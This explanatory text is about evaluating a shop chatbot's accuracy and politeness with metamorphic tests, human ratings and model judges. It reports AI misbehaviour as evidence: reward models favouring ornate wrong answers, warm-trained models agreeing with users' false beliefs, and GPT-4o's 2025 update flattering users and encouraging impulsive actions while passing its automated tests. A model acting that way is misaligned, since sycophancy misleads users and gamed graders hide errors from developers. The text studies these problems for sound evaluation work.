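| "Can I return headphones I bought 40 days ago?" | "Can I return headphones I bought 50 days ago?" | If `returnable` was false, it stays false |

The first test has to compare the field, because the right answer begins with "no" for the original question and "yes" for the new one.

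A test based on a badly chosen relation will fail good answers. Racharak and colleagues include a test in which adding a negation should reverse the answer. Their example changes "would it be common to find a penguin in Miami?" to "would it be not uncommon to find a penguin in Miami?" But "not uncommon" means fairly common, so the answer should stay the same.

When the relation is valid, a failure is strong evidence of an error. If the chatbot accepts the headphones in one wording and refuses them in another, at least one answer must be wrong. Passing is much weaker evidence that the answers are correct, because a model that learned a common misconception in training may repeat it however the tester words the question. Repeated answers may also agree only because the temperature is 0.

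The shop's old policy page would have the same effect. With 60 days in the prompt, the chatbot could accept the 40-day-old headphones in every sample and rewording, and at 50 days too. It would pass both tests in the table and a groundedness check. To catch the mistake, the tester has to compare the answer or the page with the shop's current policy.

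## How do tests measure politeness and other properties of style?

A grader can check whether the return period is 30 days by reading the shop's policy, but there is no such document for how rude it is to write "learn to read a receipt". The closest thing to a reference answer for tone is how people react to the words, so researchers ask several people to rate the same texts, then test automatic methods against those ratings.

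### What makes a request sound polite?

*A Computational Approach to Politeness with Application to Social Factors* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues, 2013) introduced the Stanford Politeness Corpus, which contains requests from Wikipedia and the question-and-answer sites of Stack Exchange. Five people in the United States rated each of 10,957 requests by imagining that a co-worker had emailed it to them and moving a slider between "very impolite" and "very polite". Because some people use more of the slider than others, the researchers converted each person's ratings to a common scale before averaging the five ratings for each request. An average request scores 0, and a more polite one scores above 0.

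The raters often agreed about the most and least polite requests but rarely about those in between. Among requests from Wikipedia, all five raters moved the slider in the same direction for 62% of the least polite quarter and 51% of the most polite quarter, but for only 8% and 3% of the two middle quarters. A test that sorts every reply into polite or rude will therefore include many cases on which people disagree.

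The researchers also measured how particular wordings affected the Wikipedia scores. A random sample of requests would average 0, with 25% in the most polite quarter.

| Wording | Example | Average score | In the most polite quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thanks | "I really appreciate that you've done them." | 0.87 | 78% |
| "Please" inside the sentence | "Could you please say more" | 0.49 | 57% |
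| "Could" or "would" | "Could you" | 0.47 | 52% |
| "Can" or "will" | "Can you" | 0.09 | 27% |
| "Please" at the start | "Please do not remove warnings" | −0.30 | 22% |
| "You" at the start | "You've reverted yourself" | −0.30 | 17% |
| Insisting on a fact | "In fact you did link" | −0.38 | 13% |

"Please" is a poor measure of politeness because its effect depends on its position. At the start of a sentence it usually introduces an order, which can make it seem insincere. Inside a sentence it often follows "could you", so its high politeness score there may come partly from the words around it. Reply A is courteous without it, and "Please stop wasting our time" would still be rude.

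### Who is speaking, and who is judging?

People's politeness also varies with their role. On Stack Exchange, users who had asked a question wrote more polite requests than those who replied, and Wikipedia editors became less polite after they were elected administrators. The corpus doesn't measure how a customer would react to a refusal from a shop, because its raters imagined reading an email from a colleague.

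Ratings can vary even when the situation is fixed. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) collected about seven ratings for each of 3,718 workplace emails, on a scale from 1 to 5. Agreement between raters was 0.43, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper also cites earlier evidence that agreement depends on whether the raters are native speakers. The 506 raters were meant to be broadly representative of the US population, according to *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025). Their average rating may therefore not suit a shop with customers in Japan or Brazil.

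### Five ways to test reply B

The shop could test the tone of reply B with a word list, a trained classifier, a yes/no question to an LLM judge, a 1-to-5 scale, or a comparison with another reply. Three more messages help to show the differences:

- **Curt:** "We can't take them back."
- **Sarcastic:** "Congratulations, you only missed the deadline by ten days!"
- **Condescending:** "Thank you for asking! Counting to 30 can be tricky, but I'm afraid we can't take the headphones back."

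The table gives likely results, not measurements.

| Instrument | Reply B | Curt | Sarcastic | Condescending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of swear words and insults | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Classifier trained on polite and rude requests | Probably rude | Unclear | Probably polite | Probably polite |
| "Does it insult, mock or blame the customer?" | Yes | No | Probably yes | Probably yes |
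| Score from 1 to 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 4 |
| Comparison with reply A | A is better | A is better | A is better | A is probably better |

The word list doesn't flag reply B because each word in the reply is harmless alone. Word lists do better on ordinary requests, where politeness depends more on stock phrases. *Studying Politeness across Cultures Using English Twitter and Mandarin Weibo* (2020) tested a list called PoliteLex on the Stanford corpus, and it did only slightly worse than the Stanford researchers' own tool.

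A classifier learns from rated examples how much weight to give each word or construction. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues trained theirs on the most and least polite quarters of the requests, leaving out the half that people found hardest to classify. It was right for 83.8% of the Wikipedia requests, while a new group of human raters matched the original ratings for 86.7%. When trained on Wikipedia and tested on Stack Exchange, it was right for 67.5%, compared with 80.9% for people. The shop's refusals differ from Wikipedia requests even more than Stack Exchange requests do, so the shop would need to test the classifier on its own replies.

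The yes/no question matches the shop's hard requirement, but it can't distinguish the curt message from reply A. A scale can, although the shop then has to decide which scores are acceptable. A comparison needs no cutoff, but it only ranks the replies, so reply B would win against a message full of swearing.

Zhao and Hawkins used comparisons in a second experiment, in which people and three language models wrote feedback on someone's work. Evaluators preferred the model's reply to the human one in 66% of trials. But even when the work was good, the models hedged and sounded distant, while people tended to be warmer and more direct. The researchers warn that listeners could mistake such hedged praise for criticism. The evaluators' choices didn't reveal this problem, perhaps because some evaluators picked whichever reply sounded nicer.

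### Insults in polite words

Linguists call hostile speech in a polite form "mock politeness". Kang, Gong and colleagues built a test of it from the Chinese television drama *Empresses in the Palace* in *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026). In one scene, a consort congratulates a rival on becoming pregnant after just a few days. The words are kind, but everyone present knows that the Emperor has hardly visited the rival, so the consort is questioning whether he is the father.

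The 1,592 items rely on an expert's commentary about what the characters mean. When models classified lines as genuinely polite, mock polite or openly rude, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.7 Flash were both right 89.6% of the time, compared with 59.4% for the older GPT-5. Describing how each listener would react was harder, and GPT-6 Astra had the best score at 58.4%. A judge may therefore recognise a veiled insult but fail to predict whether the customer will notice it.

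The evidence is less clear on whether defining mock politeness in the prompt helps. *The Mask of Civility* (Zhang, Xiang and Liu, 2026) tested six models on 100 Chinese dialogues with four prompts. GPT-5.1 classified 81% correctly with basic instructions, 78% with definitions, 70% with one example of each class, and 84% with both definitions and examples. With both, all six models scored between 83% and 88%, the narrowest range of the four prompts. Kang and colleagues found that a textbook definition lowered the scores of all three models they tested, by 4.6 to 15.8 points. Their questions also covered the speaker's intentions and the listeners' thoughts, and answering those depends on knowing the story. An excerpt from the expert's commentary raised one model's score from 65.7% to 85.2%, but the excerpt largely explained the answer.

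For the shop, the judge should at least see the customer's question, because the tone of a reply can depend on it. For example, "Congratulations" is sarcastic rather than sincere if she has just missed a deadline instead of winning a prize.

### A vague judge prompt and a better one

A developer might start with this prompt:

```text
Rate the politeness of this reply from 1 to 5.
```

An instruction that only asks a model judge to rate politeness out of 5 leaves unclear what separates a 3 from a 4 and whether a refusal can earn a 5. The judge may also give nearly everything the top score. In *EmplifAI* (2026), a study of Japanese medical conversations, a model judge gave one system's dialogues average scores of 4.97 to 5 on all seven criteria, including empathy, but human raters did not give them perfect scores.

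A better prompt defines each level and gives examples near the boundaries:

```text
You will see a customer's question and a shop's reply.
Grade only how the reply treats the customer.
Ignore its length and whether its facts are right.
```

A reply scores 0 for politeness if it insults, mocks or blames the customer, openly or in polite words. "Learn to read a receipt" is openly insulting, while "Thank you for asking! Counting to 30 can be tricky" mocks the customer in polite words.

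1: It is civil, but it refuses without thanks or regret.
   "We can't take them back."

2: It is civil, and any refusal includes thanks or regret.
   "I'm afraid we can't take them back."

A plain statement of the dates is not blame.
Quote the words that decided the grade, then give the grade.
```

A response that scores 0 breaks the shop's hard requirement, while one that scores 1 breaks only the soft one. The scale has three levels because the shop doesn't need finer distinctions. Martynov, Mordasheva and colleagues (2025), in *Eye of Judgement*, made a similar choice for POLLUX, a Russian-language benchmark. Most of its 66 criteria use scores of 0, 1 and 2, which they describe as inadequate, acceptable and excellent.

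This scale wouldn't suit the shop's comedy character, whose replies should all score 0. Sarcasm may also need its own scale, since it can be friendly. *ValueScope* (2024) gives human raters one five-level scale from very rude to very polite and another from very genuine to very sarcastic.

The examples can come from real disagreements. For *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), five people rated 36 items and wrote short reasons for their ratings. The researchers stored these as examples, and the system selected some of them for each new reply the judge graded. The researchers then compared the judge's ratings with people's ratings on separate items. The shop should also compare its judge with people on separate items, because grading the prompt's own examples correctly is little evidence that the judge will grade new replies correctly.

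### How closely do judges agree with people?

Simple percentages can exaggerate agreement, as with the judge that would match people on 79% of the FACTS Grounding responses by accepting them all. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A judge that always gives the same answer has a κ of 0, because chance alone would produce all its agreement. Perfect agreement gives a κ of 1.

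How well people agree with each other helps show what a good κ would be. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people and a judge decided whether responses broke particular rules about undesirable behaviour. The judge agreed with people 86.7% of the time (κ = 0.71), and people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (κ = 0.76).

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with three experts on 200 conversations in which one person responded to another's troubles. They asked 21 questions in all, and used a version of κ that gives partial credit for near misses. The median was 0.58 between experts and 0.60 between Gemini and the experts. Results varied greatly between questions:

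| Question about the response | Experts with each other | Gemini with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Does it encourage the person to say more? | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Does it offer practical advice? | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Does it express warmth or concern? | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Is it easy to understand, with accurate language? | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Does it dismiss the person's emotions? | 0.49 | 0.17 |

Agreement was high for behaviour visible in the text, such as asking questions. Even experts had low agreement on clarity, so a better judge wouldn't solve the problem. Gemini was much worse than the experts at recognising dismissiveness, the tested property closest to condescension.

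The measured level of agreement also depends on the metric. The experts' average F1 was 64% on three-level scales and 32% on seven-level ones, partly because F1 treats a 5 and a 6 as complete disagreement. Their agreement as measured by weighted κ was higher on the seven-level scales than on the three-level ones.

Experts also judge responses differently from the people who received them. For six of nine questions about how a response made them feel, the recipients' ratings matched crowdworkers' (median κ of 0.33) better than experts' (0.11). Kumar and colleagues suggest that recipients and crowdworkers may both have rated generously. Still, a shop that cares about its customers' reactions should include some customers among its raters.

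*Not What, But How* (Pawar, Masud and colleagues, 2026) describes FRANZ, a system for auditing how models frame their responses. A judge is given a definition of each trait and decides whether the response shows it. Two people checked the judge's labels for 150 responses per task.

| Trait | Labels that each person considered right |
|---|---|
| Empathy | 94% and 95% |
| Validation of the user's feelings | 83% and 87% |
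| Readable, brief and well structured | 71% and 84% |
| Relevant to the question | 51% and 73% |

The figures for empathy may be too high, because many of the traits were rare and a judge can be right about a rare trait by usually answering "no". The two people also assessed existing labels instead of choosing their own, which may have made them more likely to agree.

Automated judges are particularly weak at recognising indirect criticism. In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a judge classify remarks by politeness strategy. It matched people on 91% of 43 remarks about a game (κ = 0.88), but the test included only remarks on which both human raters had agreed. On 135 pieces of feedback from Zhao and Hawkins's study, it matched the human labels on 70% (κ = 0.59), recognising all 31 blunt remarks but only 1 of 14 hints. Li and colleagues point out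 that the people who labelled the feedback knew the speaker's true opinion, which makes a remark such as "It was interesting" easier to classify.

Some judges are more useful for comparing models than for filtering replies. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), the correlation between judges' and people's ratings of 300 individual replies ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness. Averaging the ratings for each model improved agreement substantially because some of the errors cancelled out. Averaging doesn't help the shop catch an individual rude message before it reaches a customer.

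Judges can still be attractive because human ratings are expensive. Martynov and colleagues' experts spent 24,447 hours grading outputs for POLLUX, at a cost of $262,316. GPT-4o's grades had an average rank correlation of 0.67 with the experts', across criteria covering both content and style. In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026), GPT-4o's rank correlation with average human ratings was 0.65 for empathy and 0.54 for respectful tone.

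### Correcting a pass rate for the judge's mistakes

If the shop knows how often its judge makes each kind of mistake, it can correct the overall pass rate. Suppose a share θ of its replies are truly polite. The judge accepts a share q₁ of the polite replies and rejects a share q₀ of the rude ones. The share that it passes, p, includes polite replies that it rightly accepts and rude ones that it misses:

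p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. If the judge passes 80% of replies, accepts 95% of polite ones and rejects 60% of rude ones, then

θ = (0.80 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 73%

For 1,000 replies, this means:

| Replies | Judge passes | Judge rejects | Total |
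|---|---|---|---|
| Truly polite | 691 | 36 | 727 |
| Truly rude | 109 | 164 | 273 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The correction estimates how many replies are rude, but doesn't identify the 109 that passed.

The uncorrected rate can also be too low. If 99% of the replies were polite, this judge would pass only about 94%, because it would wrongly reject 5% of the polite ones. The two kinds of mistake cancel out when about 89% of replies are polite.

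### How many replies do people need to label?

The shop can learn q₁ and q₀ only by having people label some of the replies that the judge has graded. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this for a model that decided whether points in different scientific reviews were similar. People labelled 164 pairs of points, and the model correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 others. The paper used these rates to correct the model's results for 65,704 pairs.

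A random sample may contain too few rude replies to estimate q₀. If 1% of the shop's replies are rude, 200 random ones will include about two. The shop can add rude replies, since the formula doesn't require the sample to have the same share of them as the full set. But the added replies have to be as hard to recognise as real ones. If the staff write only obvious insults, the estimate of q₀ will be too high.

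Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to calculate the uncertainty. For n test replies and a labelled sample with m₁ polite and m₀ rude replies, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

With 1,000 test replies and 100 human-labelled replies of each kind, the method gives the shop a 95% confidence interval of about 64% to 82%. Grading more replies with the judge would shrink only the first term, because the other two depend on the number of human labels.

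The shop might do better without the judge. If people labelled 200 random replies and found 73% polite, the interval would be about 67% to 79%. Lee and colleagues prove that a judge must be accurate enough for correcting its results to give a more precise estimate than using the same number of labels directly. If the judge is equally accurate on polite and impolite replies, its accuracy must be at least about 85%, and higher if polite replies are very common or very rare. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two responses, but one was on an easier benchmark.

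### When the correction makes things worse

The denominator, q₀ + q₁ − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts polite and rude replies equally often. When J is small, a slight error in q₀ or q₁ changes the result a lot. The next table compares the shop's judge with a weaker one.

| Judge | J | Estimate if q₀ is 5 points lower | Estimate | Estimate if q₀ is 5 points higher |
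|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 95% of polite replies, rejects 60% of rude ones, passes 80% overall | 0.55 | 70% | 73% | 75% |
| Accepts 85% of polite replies, rejects 30% of rude ones, passes 81% overall | 0.15 | 60% | 73% | 80% |

Comparing two chatbots adds another risk, because the judge may miss more of one chatbot's mistakes than the other's. Suppose the shop changes models and the share of polite replies stays at 73%, but the rude ones are now mostly sarcastic and the judge rejects only 30% of them. The judge will then pass 88% of all replies. If the shop still uses the old value of 60% for q₀, the corrected rate will also be 88%, and the new model will seem far more polite than the old one.

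Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this kind of error with multiple-choice questions. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, J was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. In one biology comparison, using the same error rates to correct both models' scores led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was more accurate. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting the values and their difference with confidence intervals.

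A method called PPI++ is less sensitive to a weak judge. It starts with the share of a labelled sample that people found polite, then adjusts it using the judge:

Estimate = people's rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate for all replies − judge's rate in the sample)

Suppose people find 74% of 200 random replies polite, while the judge passes 82% of the same replies and 80% of the full set. With λ = 0.5, the estimate is 74 + 0.5 × (80 − 82), or 73%. The method sets λ to reduce the variance, so if the judge's verdicts are only weakly related to people's, λ is near 0 and the estimate stays close to the people's rate. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ stayed reliable where the shared correction failed. But it needs new labels for each model, and Lee and colleagues show that the basic form of the method is biased if the share of polite replies in the labelled sample differs from that in the full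 set. A sample with extra rude replies helps to estimate q₀ but would therefore be unsuitable for this method.

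## Does a pleasant manner mislead graders or make models less accurate?

The shop tells its politeness judge to ignore whether the facts are right. An accuracy judge needs to be told to ignore politeness, and even then it may give a charming wrong answer too much credit, which would be a fault in the grading. Training a chatbot to be charming might also make it wrong more often, which would be a fault in the model. And a customer's rudeness or flattery might change the answer she receives. Evidence about one of these effects is of little use in judging the others.

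### Long answers with mistakes and short answers without

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) ran an early experiment on graders with 40 general questions. GPT-4 wrote six kinds of answer to each question. One kind was correct, three contained factual errors, and two had the spelling or grammar mistakes of someone learning English. GPT-4 wrote each kind at about 100 words and at about 50, making twelve answers per question. One answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day for coping with stress.

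The graders were 377 crowdworkers, 20 experts and two language models, GPT-4 and Claude-1. They saw two answers at a time and chose the better one or called it a tie. The researchers turned the choices into Elo ratings, which chess players use. If two answers have ratings R₁ and R₂, the expected score of the first, counting a tie as half a win, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

| Kind of answer | Crowdworkers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
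|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| About three minor errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| About three major errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Correct with grammar mistakes, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

The long answers with major errors had an expected score of 58% against the short correct ones when crowdworkers judged them, and 31% when experts did. GPT-4 rated the short correct answers above answers with major errors but below answers with minor errors. It also rated fluent answers with major errors above correct answers with bad grammar.

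Some of the preference for length was reasonable, because level of detail was one of the grading criteria and 50 words may not cover a broad question. The experts' ratings are also less certain because they are based on only 200 comparisons. But in some of its explanations, GPT-4 identified the factual errors in a long answer and still ranked it above a short correct one.

Wu and Aji then asked for separate judgements of accuracy, helpfulness and language. This made GPT-4 noticeably better at judging accuracy but did not significantly improve crowdworkers' judgements. The crowdworkers rarely checked facts unless an error was glaring, and a separate question about accuracy helps little when graders don't know the answer and won't look it up.

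### Crossing right and wrong with plain and ornate

The models in that experiment are very old, and its short answers contained less information than its long ones. A later benchmark, *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), separates content from style more carefully. It tests reward models, which give each answer a numerical score. Developers use these scores to train language models, so if a reward model overrates a style, models trained on its scores can learn to write in that style.

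In one example, a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat mentions quantum superposition and scores 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" makes the sentence wrong but lowers the score by only 0.01, to 4.47. Adding a few words about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics then raises the score by 0.19, to 4.66.

The benchmark has 1,327 prompts about chat, code, mathematics and safety. Each prompt has a right and a wrong answer, and each answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with headings, lists and other formatting. This allows nine comparisons per prompt. As *AdaJudge* (2026) explains, they fall into three groups:

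- **Easy:** the right answer has the more elaborate style.
- **Normal:** both answers have the same style.
- **Hard:** the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

A reward model unaffected by style would be about equally accurate on all three. The table shows, for three of the models, the share of comparisons in which each scored the right answer higher. Guessing would give 50%.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
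|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |

Skywork had the best average of nearly 40 models, but it did worse than guessing when the wrong answer looked more impressive. On the hard comparisons in mathematics, it was right only 28.4% of the time. SOLAR had the opposite bias and did better when the right answer was plainer. Nemotron had almost the same average as Skywork but was much less sensitive to style.

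GPT-4o produced the concise answers by summarising the detailed ones, so some summaries may have lost steps that a grader needed. This could explain part of the fall on hard comparisons, but not the Schrödinger example, where the added words contain no useful information.

These results are from 2024 and don't show how biased today's judges are, so a team that relies on a current judge would have to measure its bias. *RM-R1* (2025) and *AdaJudge* still use the benchmark to test newer reward models.

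### How style control adjusts a leaderboard

Votes by users have a similar problem. On Chatbot Arena, a user who prefers the longer of two answers may be rewarding its content, its length or both. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes a way to estimate the two effects separately. The usual ranking gives each model a strength β and predicts the votes from the difference between two models' strengths. Style control adds terms for differences in style:

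P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. The four z values compare the answers' length, headings, bold text and lists. For length, the calculation starts with

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

and then puts the result on a common scale. Dividing by the total makes the difference relative. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. A regression, which finds the values that best fit the votes, estimates the strengths β and the style effects γ together.

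Length had the largest effect, with a γ of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. Suppose model A has a strength of 0.1 and model B has a strength of 0, but B's answers are longer by one unit on the common scale. A's expected share of the votes is σ(0.1 − 0.249), or 46%. It would be 52% if both models' answers had the same style.

When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the effect of lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. The increase apparently came from the length of the answers that contained lists. The full adjustment moved Grok-2 mini from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

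The regression can't show whether length itself won the votes. A worked explanation makes an answer both longer and better, so the regression may count a real improvement as style. It also can't adjust for aspects of style that nobody measured. LMSYS acknowledges that the analysis is observational and suggests randomised trials. Even with a perfect adjustment, the scores would still measure what voters like, not whether answers are correct, because voters won't penalise a false claim they don't notice.

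The 2024 version did not measure warmth. Arena later added emoji count and tone, using Gemini 2.0 Flash to classify the tone of each reply on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and slightly negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative replies also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them.

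The adjustment lowered the rank of an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and raised that of Claude 3.7. The leaderboard's operators had said that Meta customised the experimental model "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The votes show that the cheerful tone of its replies accounts for part of their success, but not that the replies were less accurate.

### Does training for warmth cause mistakes?

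A biased grader misjudges an existing answer. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute asked a different question, whether making a model warmer changes the facts in its answers. Their preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), was later published in *Nature* under a more cautious title, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026).

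The researchers took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations, containing 3,667 replies. They told GPT-4o to rewrite each reply to sound warmer, with more empathy, informal language and validation of the user's feelings, without changing the meaning or facts. They compared a sample of 50 rewrites with the originals, then trained five models on the rewritten replies: Llama 3.1 in two sizes, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o.

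Five original models and their warm versions answered questions from four tests. On average, the warm versions gave a higher share of wrong answers than the originals on every test.

| Test | What it covers | Rise in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical knowledge | 8.6 points |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 8.4 points |
| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories | 5.4 points |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 4.9 points |

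After adjusting for differences between models and tests, Ibrahim and colleagues put the average rise in error rate at 7.43 percentage points. A model that had been wrong on 15 of 100 questions would be wrong on about 22. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, and Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) write in the university's press release that warm chatbots are "up to 30% less accurate". The averages are a better guide to what a developer should expect.

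What the user said also affected the answers. The researchers added sentences about the user's feelings, relationship with the chatbot or reasons for asking, and sometimes a false belief. In one message, the user said they felt down and thought the Earth was flat. The original model corrected the mistake, while the warm model's reply expressed sympathy and agreed with it.

| Added to the question | Extra wrong answers from warm models |
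|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 points |
| Sadness | 11.9 points |
| Admiration or deference towards the chatbot | 5.24 points |
| A false belief | 11 points |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

The figures compare warm models with the originals under the same conditions. The originals also made more mistakes when users stated false beliefs, so a warm model's total error rate in those cases is higher than the table alone suggests.

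### Was warmth really the cause?

Any further training can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. Further training alone therefore doesn't explain the warm models' mistakes.

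Shorter replies and a general loss of ability also fit poorly as explanations for the warm models' extra errors. Their replies averaged 734 characters instead of 877, but adjusting for length reduced the rise in errors only from 7.43 to 6.99 points. A general loss of ability should have lowered scores on other tests too, but four of the five warm models did about as well as before on a broad knowledge test, and all five did on school mathematics. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, fell by 8.6 points on the knowledge test.

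GPT-4o graded the answers, so style bias is a concern here too. If it favoured a warm tone, it would have overlooked mistakes in the warm replies and made the rise in errors look smaller than it was. A more serious problem is that the researchers left out replies in which a model declined to answer, except on the conspiracy test. If warmth training also made models less willing to say "I don't know", part of the rise could come from more guessing.

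The experiment can't separate the effect of warmth from the effects of other changes in the rewritten text. Validating a user's feelings is close to validating the user's opinions, and a model may learn both from the same examples. The cold replies differed from the warm ones in directness as well as emotion. Ibrahim and colleagues accept this and don't claim that every way of making a model warm will have the same effect. They suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists.

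Most shops will write a prompt instead of training a model. The researchers tried this with three of the models by putting the warmth instructions in the system prompt. Accuracy again tended to fall, but the drops were smaller and less consistent than after training. The largest, 14 points for Qwen and 12 for the larger Llama, came when users stated false beliefs. These are 2024 models, and a newer one may do better, but the result suggests that a shop's tests should include an upset customer who wrongly believes the return period is 60 days.

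### How GPT-4o passed its tests and flattered its users

OpenAI had a similar problem in a product that hundreds of millions of people used. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, and by 27 April it could see that the model was behaving badly. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said the cause was too much attention to short-term feedback and described the replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

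OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) gave more detail. The update combined several changes that had each looked useful alone, including a new training signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main training signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

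| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no test oracle for it when deciding whether to release the model. Some staff were studying related problems, but that work wasn't yet part of the release process. The expert testers worried about tone and style but didn't identify sycophancy as the cause. OpenAI gave more weight to users' approval than to the experts' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

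The trial couldn't have settled the matter, because users may approve of behaviour that harms them, and a thumbs-up button would record only their satisfaction. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026) reports experiments in which people discussed real conflicts with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic one were left more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, but also keener to keep using the chatbot.

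After the episode, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behaviour problems block a launch, even when user trials went well.

### Do rude questions get better answers?

Other studies vary the user's manner and keep the model unchanged. Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, put 50 multiple-choice questions to GPT-4o, each in five tones. A very polite version began "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" and a very rude one began "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" The neutral version had no opening sentence. Average accuracy over ten runs rose from 80.8% with very polite prompts to 84.8% with very rude ones.

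The four-point gap is two questions out of 50. Even if rudeness corrected two answers and spoiled none, two changes would go in the same direction half the time by chance. The researchers reported much stronger statistical results because they compared scores from the ten runs of the same questions. That comparison shows that the difference recurs on those 50 questions, but it gives no evidence about other questions.

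In *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested three models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout) on 1,446 questions in six subjects, using three tones. They averaged the ten runs for each question before comparing tones. Only 4 of the 54 comparisons were statistically significant, all in philosophy or law. About three would be expected to pass the 5% threshold by chance if tone had no effect, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons.

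Tone may still have a small effect. All four significant results favoured neutral wording, three over rude wording and one over very polite wording. Accuracy was higher with the gentler wording in 27 of the 36 comparisons involving very rude prompts, lower in 5 and the same in 4. When the researchers combined subjects, Llama scored 1.9 points higher on the humanities with neutral prompts than with very rude ones. If rudeness affects these models, it probably lowers their accuracy slightly, which is the opposite of the earlier result.

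In a follow-up also titled *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2026) first repeated the original test. This time GPT-4o scored 82.2% with very polite prompts and 82.6% with very rude ones, so the advantage of rudeness shrank from 4 points to 0.4. They then tested four models on 570 questions from 57 subjects, adding flattery and threats.

| Model | Neutral | Very polite | Very rude | Flattering | Threatening |
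|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 81.0% | 81.2% | 80.8% | 79.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 89.8% | 90.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9% | 72.6% | 67.0% | 60.5% | 64.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 82.4% | 80.3% | 78.0% | 78.1% | 71.2% |

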